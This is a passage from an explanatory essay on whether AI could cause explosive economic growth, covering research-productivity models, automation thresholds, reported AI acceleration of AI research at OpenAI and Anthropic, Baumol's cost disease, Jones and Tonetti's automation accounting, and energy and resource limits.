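Jones's result depends on β, and in 2020 he, Bloom, Van Reenen and Webb measured how fast ideas get harder to find. Their paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are improving, divided by the number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

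Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this growth, about 35 percent a year, for over four decades, but by 2014 doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips had been falling by about 7 percent a year, so it halved about every ten years. For the whole American economy, the authors estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had, if anything, slowed, and that research productivity had halved every 13 years on average.

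Some growth theorists had defended the assumption of constant research productivity by arguing that a growing economy makes more kinds of product and spreads its researchers across them. Total research effort could then rise even if the effort behind each product stayed the same. The chip figures are hard to explain this way because they follow a single product line, and the authors also found that research productivity had fallen in medicine and in work on crop yields.

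The 18-fold figure, often cited as evidence against explosive growth, is less discouraging than it looks. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose about 3-million-fold. With growth rates of 35 percent a year for chips and about 7 percent for research effort, Jones's formula gives a ratio β/λ of about 0.2, compared with about 3 for the economy as a whole. Ideas were getting harder to find in both, but far more slowly in chips, which matters a great deal once chips can do research.

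### What happens when AI does the research

Suppose that AI does all research, running on a fixed stock of computers. As the technology improves, each computer gets through more research. Write Z for the amount of compute and η (eta) for the percentage rise in research per computer that comes with a 1 percent rise in technology. Research effort is then

R = Z × A^η

Putting this into Jones's equation for the growth rate gives

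g = c × Z^λ × A^(λη−β)

Whether growth speeds up now depends on the sign of λη − β, the exponent that takes the place of φ in the earlier equation for explosive growth. When technology doubles, the machines can do 2^η times as much research. Because of duplication, this speeds up discovery by a factor of only 2^(λη). Meanwhile, the next improvement becomes 2^β times harder to find. If λη is larger than β, the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty, and growth speeds up. If β is larger, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the work and getting better at it.

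The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first one takes a year.

| λη − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| −1 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, while in the bottom row the fourth doubling alone takes eight years. Falling research productivity therefore does not by itself rule out an explosion. A positive β means that ideas are getting harder to find, but β prevents an explosion only if it is at least as large as λη.

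The calculation holds the number of computers fixed. In a whole economy, better technology also raises output, and some of that output can buy more computers. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the 2023 paper that set the tenfold threshold, builds its main argument on this loop. At present labour is probably the only important input that people cannot expand in step with the economy. If AI can replace it, all the inputs can grow together. Ideas are non-rival, so doubling every input more than doubles output, which pays for more inputs, and growth accelerates. Epoch AI also considered the objection that returns to research might diminish too steeply for growth to accelerate, but judged that the best available estimates did not support it. It put the odds that growth will reach 30 percent a year or more this century at about even.

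### The 13 percent threshold

AI does not yet do all research, so it matters how much it would have to do for growth to explode. Suppose machines do a share *a* of research tasks, people do the rest, and the two combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. Research effort then grows with A^(aη), and the condition for an explosion becomes a × λη > β. For chips, with β/λ at 0.2 and η at 1, growth in technology would explode once machines did more than about a fifth of the research.

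Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) worked out this kind of condition for a network of sectors whose discoveries help one another. For instance, better chips speed up work on AI software, and better software speeds up work on chips. A sector whose own feedback is too weak for explosive growth may still achieve it with help from the others, so the network as a whole needs less automation. With Cobb-Douglas functions, the authors put the threshold at roughly 13 percent of tasks.

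This number is startlingly low, and it depends heavily on the Cobb-Douglas assumption. In a Cobb-Douglas function the elasticity of substitution is one, so enough of a cheap input can always make up for a scarce one. If machines do 13 percent of research tasks and become a million times more productive, research effort rises sixfold with the same number of people. However few tasks the machines can do, research effort can keep rising without limit as they become more productive.

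An elasticity below one limits how much automating a fixed share of tasks can increase research. At 0.61, a value that some models of AI and growth use, unlimited machine effort on 13 percent of tasks could raise total research by at most 43 percent, because research would still depend on people doing the other tasks. An explosion is still possible, but only if automation keeps spreading to new tasks fast enough. Even with Cobb-Douglas, growth would accelerate slowly at first after crossing the threshold. If the exponent in the growth equation is only 0.01 and growth starts at 2 percent a year, output takes 5,000 years to become infinite.

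### Efficiency against capability

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, started from a weakness in models that treat units of research as interchangeable. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's best researchers. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for students, and also for many copies of a weak AI system.

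The paper therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Tadepalli defines a software-driven intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating while the number of human researchers and the stock of computers stay fixed, and finds that it requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

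If only efficiency improves, the machines finish their own tasks faster but then have to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same computers have to cover all of it. The number of AIs doing research has then in effect stopped growing, and Jones's result that a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth applies to them as it does to people.

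In symbols, let the share of tasks that only people can do shrink in proportion to A^(−μ), where μ (mu) measures how fast capability improves, and let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. An explosion requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first inequality is the condition for full automation derived above. The second is easier to meet when tasks substitute well for each other, and its right-hand side goes to zero as σ approaches one, the Cobb-Douglas case. Both inequalities require only that the human share keep shrinking fast enough, so AI never has to do every task.

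Tadepalli turned each inequality into a ratio that can be estimated from data. For efficiency, the ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The main evidence is the fall in the compute that models need to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with other estimates, it suggests that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in natural logarithms. Research staff at the leading AI companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives a ratio of 1.07.

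To measure capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this progress to software and the rest to more computing power. Long tasks are rarer than short ones, and Tadepalli estimated from METR's set of tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people.

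| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Returns to capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above one | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations that drew each input from the range of published estimates. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a more reliable result. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

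A ratio of 1.07 is also barely explosive. By Tadepalli's formula, the growth rate of AI technology would in the long run rise by only 5 percent each time cumulative research doubled. Doubling the growth rate would take about 20,000 times as much cumulative research, compared with 1.6 times as much at the top of the interval, 2.52. For a long time, a ratio of 1.07 would look much more like 0.95 than like 2.5, although most of the attention goes to whether the ratio is above or below one.

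The figure of 1.07 may be too high. AI researchers need computers to run experiments as well as AI assistants, but Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out, and the calculation divides by growth in staff alone. If part of the past progress came from running more experiments, researchers with a fixed stock of computers would achieve less than the ratio implies. Efficiency also cannot improve for ever, because some computations provably need a minimum number of steps. Explosive growth in AI software would not necessarily cause explosive growth in GDP, because most GDP comes from work that better software only partly speeds up.

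### What the AI companies report

The companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the tasks that its researchers hand to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

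These are very large gains for seven months, but they measure success on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not the share of all research that AI can do. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success rates also vary widely by kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The low figure is relevant to Tadepalli's argument because better code for running models is one way to get more AI work out of each chip.

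OpenAI also measured its researchers' use of agents, which in October ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. These figures don't directly measure how good the research was, and researchers complained in interviews about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

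Anthropic's index is closer to the measure that the growth models require. The Rundown AI reports that the company's AI model, Claude, led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The index weights tasks by the time people spend on them. Taken at face value, 26 percent is already twice the 13 percent threshold. But in the growth models, a task counts as automated only when it no longer needs people, whereas "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Some of the ratings also came from Claude itself.

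A more direct test is whether AI development has sped up. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

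Outsiders cannot fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI's contribution is the hardest part to assess, since this was not a controlled experiment. Still, an outside team with unusual access found a large acceleration, and Lorica reports that the team saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much researchers' labour would have to increase to double the pace of AI progress. Progress in AI comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. If only software progress speeds up, it has to be perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research needs both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, labour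 has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up and Cotra's calculation uses the same Cobb-Douglas assumption as the 13 percent threshold. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, even a tenfold increase in labour might not double progress. The point about easy ideas holds either way. The human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to keep progress at its new pace, and rise faster still for progress to keep accelerating.

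## From 1967: how the slowest tasks hold back growth

The low threshold for an explosion in research holds only if cheap machine work can make up for scarce human work. The best-known reason to doubt this comes from William Baumol, a Princeton economist who wanted to explain why the costs of American cities kept rising. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) divided the economy into activities whose productivity keeps rising and those whose productivity can hardly rise.

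### Baumol's cost disease

Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In other activities, people pay for the work itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of players' time, and neither critics nor audience would welcome a version that took less. A more ordinary example is teaching, whose quality people judge partly by class size.

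Suppose output per hour rises by 2 percent a year in factories and not at all in concert halls. Musicians can leave for factory jobs, so in the long run their pay has to rise as fast as factory pay. The cost of a factory-made air conditioner stays the same, because higher productivity offsets higher wages. Concert halls pay the higher wages without any gain in productivity, so the cost of a concert doubles every 35 years. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

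What happens next depends on the buyers. Baumol thought that large and stately houses had almost disappeared because they cost so much to run, and that fine handmade pottery had become a luxury. But families kept paying for college as fees rose. If people insist on the original proportion of concerts to air conditioners, workers have to keep moving from factories to concert halls. The economy then grows at the rate

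g = r / (1 + K × e^(rt))

where r is the growth rate of factory productivity, t is time in years and K is the number of slow-sector workers per factory worker at the start. The table puts r at 2 percent and splits a fixed workforce evenly at first, so that K is 1.

| Year | Workers in the slow sector | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 35 | 67% | 0.7% |
| 70 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 88% | 0.2% |

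People become better off, but total output never quite doubles, even though factory productivity rises for ever. Eventually almost everyone works in concert halls, which put on nearly twice as many concerts as at the start, and the few remaining factory workers make nearly twice as many air conditioners.

American data fit the pattern. In *Baumol's Diseases*, William Nordhaus studied industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that prices in industries with slow productivity growth clearly rose relative to others, while their relative output fell. Spending shifted towards these industries, which slowed overall productivity growth. The fall in relative output means buyers cut back somewhat, so the drag was smaller than in the table.

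### Infinite output of some tasks

Later economists applied Baumol's argument to tasks instead of whole sectors. A weak link is a task that output cannot do without and that improves slowly. With an elasticity of substitution of one half and two equally important tasks, the production function is

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

The same arithmetic applies to a journey with two legs of equal length. If each leg takes an hour, even a train that covered the first one instantly would only double the average speed. In the formula, if each task produces 2, total output is 1. Raising the first task's output tenfold lifts the total to 1.82, and raising it to infinity lifts the total only to 2.

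Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general version. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become infinitely productive, total output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At one half the exponent is 1, and the factor is simply 1/(1 − s).

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
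|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, infinite software would make the country about 2 percent richer, an example Charles Jones used in a talk in May 2026. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work that could be done remotely at a computer makes up about a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. The largest gains come from automating the last few tasks. In the middle column, raising the automated share from 98 to 99 percent doubles output from 50 to 100 times its original level.

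The formula leaves out one source of gain because it holds the number of people on the remaining tasks fixed. Suppose machines did all the office work, and the office workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there. Twice as many people would then do those tasks with the same stock of capital. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. That is probably too high, since an accountant cannot rewire a house without training, but it is still far from infinite.

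All these figures depend on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks. They also note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that pays for computers rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. But those computers mostly did calculations for people who did the rest of the job, and a machine that can do the whole job may be a much better substitute.

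### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) treated this elasticity as the main question. If information technology substitutes easily for other inputs, it takes over a rising share of production and growth accelerates. In one of his simulations, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. He also looked for early signs of this in American data. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists the six tests from the version he published in 2021.

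| Expected sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices were falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising by about half a point a year, so roughly a century away |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Rising, but more than a century away |

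Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests are good evidence that no acceleration was under way, but much weaker evidence about the future. In his own simulation, growth looks ordinary for decades before it takes off. The two estimates of a century or more also assume that a trend of the past few decades will continue at the same pace, but a new kind of machine could change the pace. One participant in the forum discussion similarly complained that the tests rely on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

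### Steady growth from continuous automation

Aghion and colleagues showed how weak links can restrict growth and yet be consistent with the 150 years of steady growth that have accompanied automation. In their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. At an elasticity of one half, automating 1 percent of them a year is enough for long-run annual growth of 2 percent. The number of human tasks then halves every 69 years. Over that time output quadruples, because the same workforce can put twice as many people on each remaining task and there are half as many slow tasks to hold up the rest.

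Machines end up doing nearly everything in this economy, yet their owners' share of income settles at about a third in the published simulation. The automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them, as with the goods made in Baumol's factories.

The same logic applies to research. If AI keeps taking over more research tasks, growth can be permanently higher even with a constant number of researchers, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

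Aghion and colleagues also explained why fully automating research might not cause explosive growth. New ideas may be hard to find, whoever looks for them. In their analogy, AI replaces the fishermen but "wouldn't change what is in the pond". Or some essential process may barely improve, whoever works on it. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face physical limits. And if a single step of invention still needs people, very fast AI could discourage them from doing it, because a rival's invention would replace theirs almost at once.

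### What automation has contributed since 1950

Until recently nobody had measured how much of past growth came from automation. Jones and Tonetti tried to, using official data on the American private business sector (1950–2023), agriculture (1950–2021) and four industries (1987–2017). In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

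To measure it, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines took over each task. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, such as painting the outside of a car, and estimated how far businesses had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in the private business sector in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

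They also had to assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. They support this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. Firms would then first automate tasks that people do slowly and expensively. If firms instead tended to automate tasks that used little labour, the method overstates automation's contribution.

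Labour-augmenting productivity, which is roughly output per worker adjusted for labour's share, grew by 2.3 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks contributed 1.7 divided by 0.7, or about 2.4 points a year. That is slightly more than all of the growth, leaving about −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity. Total factor productivity (TFP) still grew by 1.2 percent a year, so that growth must have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people did at their own tasks.

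Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower. In the industries where Jones and Tonetti froze automation in 1987 instead, TFP growth would have been lower by between 20 percent (computers) and 57 percent (motor vehicles).

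The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. At an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57 percent, and at 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, which would mean that productivity had fallen since 1950. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' measured lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti call the numbers preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to find the margin of error. A summary of their February 2026 talk put automation's contribution at "around half", and the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gave machines a lead of at least 5 points a year, which had become at least 3 by late March. The general finding, that machines contribute to growth mainly by spreading to new tasks, follows from weak links and is more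 secure than any of the percentages.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti next let automation speed up research, which improves the machines and leads to more automation. They ran the model twice, once continuing the pattern of the whole private business sector and once making the entire economy behave like the computer industry.

| | Continues past automation | Like the computer industry |
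|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income in the long run | Explosive only if machines can do every task | Infinite around 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at its old rate. Whether machines can eventually do every task also makes almost no difference for 75 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the same lesson from Jones's work and adds that AI might speed up medical research, a benefit that gets less attention than jobs and output.

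The year 2060 is better read as 40 years from whenever the whole economy begins to improve like the computer industry than as a forecast. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, which the American economy did not sustain in the years that followed. In the slides for Jones's May talk, the fast version is even faster, with growth of 13 percent by 2040.

The slow simulation is also closer to an explosion than it looks. In the case where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. By the paper's approximate formula, growth explodes if

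(0.5 + 1.43 × x) / 3

is at least one, where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year at the start. At 1.7 percent the result is 0.98, and at 1.75 percent it is 1. ChatGPT's estimates cannot be accurate to a twentieth of a percentage point, so the model says much more about the next few decades than about whether growth has a limit.

Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but hasten its dangers, because damage to a single link can stop the whole chain. Someone who used AI to break into the financial system could do great harm long before AI had automated enough tasks to make everyone much richer.

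### How fast the last human tasks could go

The main criticism of these simulations is that they infer AI's effects from a period with very little AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the historical accounting but notes that an economist could have built the same model ten years ago. The model does not separately represent AI that improves AI, and it assumes that research will respond to effort as it did in the past. That relationship may change if AI helps scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

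Coey also expects inventors to aim at the bottlenecks, whereas in the model new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. The cost disease encourages this, because the slowest tasks become the most expensive and so the most rewarding to automate. But that incentive was just as strong between 1950 and 2023, so the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes its effects. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. The model already lets machines replace people completely in a task, so digital workers would make a large difference only if they could do the tasks that machines cannot do now.

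A harder problem for the model is its fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat a new way of working as a better procedure for an old task, such as tilling with a tractor instead of by hand. This works well for farming, but businesses can also reorganise production so that they no longer need a task at all. In Baumol's own example, nobody has made a horn quintet more productive on stage, but he noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity. Listeners with a recording can bypass this weak link even though nobody has automated it. Coey adds that people and AI may do many of the remaining tasks together, in which case better machines would speed up the weak links too.

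A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes the dates. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The post predicts that general-purpose robots will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that the economy will grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would hardly matter.

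In the model, this disagreement can be expressed as a rate of automation. If income shares stay stable and other sources of productivity are flat, income per person grows each year by about 0.5 percent plus 1.43 times the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over that year.

| Growth in income per person | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time to halve the human share |
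|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 10% | 6.6% | 10 years |
| 30% | 21% | 3 years |

Growth of 30 percent therefore requires automation about twelve times as fast as the average since 1950. This no longer looks absurd for work at a computer, because the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling so quickly. The evidence for physical work is weaker. Bayesian Investor extends the trend in software tasks to robots and cites demonstrations of robot dexterity, but the robots in demonstrations are far from machines that customers would pay to do an electrician's work, and factories would still have to build such machines in very large numbers. Cognitive work will probably be automated faster than the past rate suggests, but 2030 looks too early for the automation of most other work.

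### Research with some of the tasks sped up

Science offers an early test, because AI has made some parts of research much faster and barely changed others. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini model, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

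If weak links hold back growth, work should pile up in front of the slow tasks, and many of the scientists described this. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They also reported substantial demand for ways to check AI's output. Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks AI is not yet good at still constrain discovery. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI has helped less in the laboratory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as expensive and slow. Researchers interviewed for Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) discuss how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

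Discovery can speed up despite a backlog. A laboratory that tests as many hypotheses as before, but chooses them from a longer list, may well learn more from each test. The survey, which relies on scientists' own impressions, supports the idea that bottlenecks move as AI speeds up some tasks, but it doesn't measure how much faster science as a whole has become. The effect should vary by field, since a computer can check a proof or a program in a way that it can't check a drug.

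Data from OpenAI show a similar unevenness. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions on about a third of the answers, and more often when the request needed more expertise.

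But the weak links may already be changing. Jones's example of work that still needs people is choosing which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often asked AI to propose what to investigate, although they usually supplied the specific research question themselves.

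## From 1972: limits set by energy, scarce goods and satisfaction

If machines did every task, slow human work would no longer hold the economy back. But the economy would still need energy and materials, and people would still have to want what it produced. Researchers have argued since the early 1970s about whether such limits stop growth, and how soon.

### Running out of materials

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*. Their computer model linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. With past trends continuing, the model economy grew until resources became too costly to extract, and then industry and population fell sharply during the twenty-first century. When the researchers doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

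*The Limits to Growth* based part of its case on how quickly growing use would exhaust reserves. It estimated that known reserves of chromium would last 420 years at the current rate of use, but only 95 years if use kept growing by 2.6 percent a year. Five times as much chromium would last 154 years at that growth rate.

Economists objected that the model in *The Limits to Growth* had no prices. When chromium becomes scarce, its price rises, so people search for more of it, recycle it and switch to other metals. Robert Solow wrote in 1974 that if other inputs can replace natural resources easily enough, the world can "get along without natural resources". Whether they can depends on the elasticity of substitution, which could be high enough for chromium but not for energy. Growth since 1972 doesn't refute the book, because its main scenario put the decline later.

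The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had made a deeper argument in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). When coal burns, its energy ends up as heat too spread out to run an engine. Every kind of production uses up concentrated energy and materials in this way, so he concluded that even an economy that had stopped growing would eventually decline. The usual reply is that the Sun supplies new energy every day, and that with enough energy people can recover scattered metals. If so, the limit is how much energy people can use per year, which physicists can calculate.

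### How long energy use can grow

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, made this calculation in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. If energy use grows at a yearly rate r, the two are equal after

ln(6000) / ln(1 + r)

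years. Murphy chose a rate of 2.3 percent because it means a tenfold rise every century. At that rate the answer is about 380 years. At 15 percent, the top of the range that Dario Amodei has suggested for GDP growth, it is about 60.

| Level of energy use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Enough waste heat to warm the Earth by 1°C | 195 | 32 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 380 | 62 |
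| The whole output of the Sun | 1,340 | 220 |

The first row applies even to power stations that emit no greenhouse gases, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The heat a planet radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 1.4 percent more heat warms the surface by about 1°C, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice. If people released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to almost 70°C. Solar power largely avoids this problem because it uses sunlight that the Earth would mostly absorb anyway, but it is limited by the amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth. Moving industry into space would help, though even using the Sun's whole output would allow only about 160 more years of 15 percent growth.

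### Value without more energy

GDP measures value, and value can grow without more energy. A phone replaces a camera, a map and a record player, and uses less material than the three together. Britain's economy is larger than it was in 2000 and uses less energy, partly because Britain now imports more goods that take energy to make. Worldwide, energy use per unit of output has fallen by about 1.5 percent a year, but output has grown faster, so total energy use has kept rising.

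This gradual decoupling delays the limit less when the economy grows faster. If output grows by 2.3 percent a year and energy per unit of output falls by 1.5 percent, energy use takes about 1,140 years to match the absorbed sunlight, instead of 380. If output grows by 15 percent, the same improvement extends the time only from 62 years to 70. To hold energy use constant at that rate of growth, people would have to halve the energy used per unit of output every five years.

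O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, are pessimistic about decoupling economic activity from energy and materials. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth, and they argue that the coupling is tight. They also cite the rebound effect: when a factory becomes more efficient, its owners produce more instead of using fewer resources. They therefore favour legal caps on resource use and expect that explosive growth would outweigh any gain in efficiency. The arithmetic supports that expectation for explosive growth, but much less so for growth of 2 percent a year, where a modest improvement in efficiency delays the limits by centuries.

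Murphy raised another objection in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), his account of a dinner conversation. If GDP keeps growing while energy use stays flat, energy's share of spending shrinks toward zero, and eventually one person could afford to buy all of it. Murphy thought this absurd, but anyone who tried to buy it all would push the price up. Energy could still limit growth if other inputs are poor substitutes for it. Suppose it accounts for 8 percent of costs and has an elasticity of substitution of one half. Then even if everything else became infinitely productive, the present energy supply would support at most 12.5 times today's output. More efficient machines would raise that ceiling, but some tasks, such as lifting a tonne of steel, require a minimum amount of energy.

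Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, extended the argument to matter in *This Can't Go On* (2021). After 8,200 years of growth at 2 percent, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Karnofsky put the number of atoms in the galaxy below 10⁷⁰, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. One reply is that real GDP measures changes in value, not a quantity of stuff. Statisticians calculate it by comparing each year with the next at current prices and multiplying the results together. The huge number would mean only that, every year, people valued the new goods 2 percent more than the old ones. It is hard to imagine this continuing for 8,200 years, but no law of physics plainly rules it out. Karnofsky himself concluded that the present rate of growth is a brief phase of history, which could end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion.

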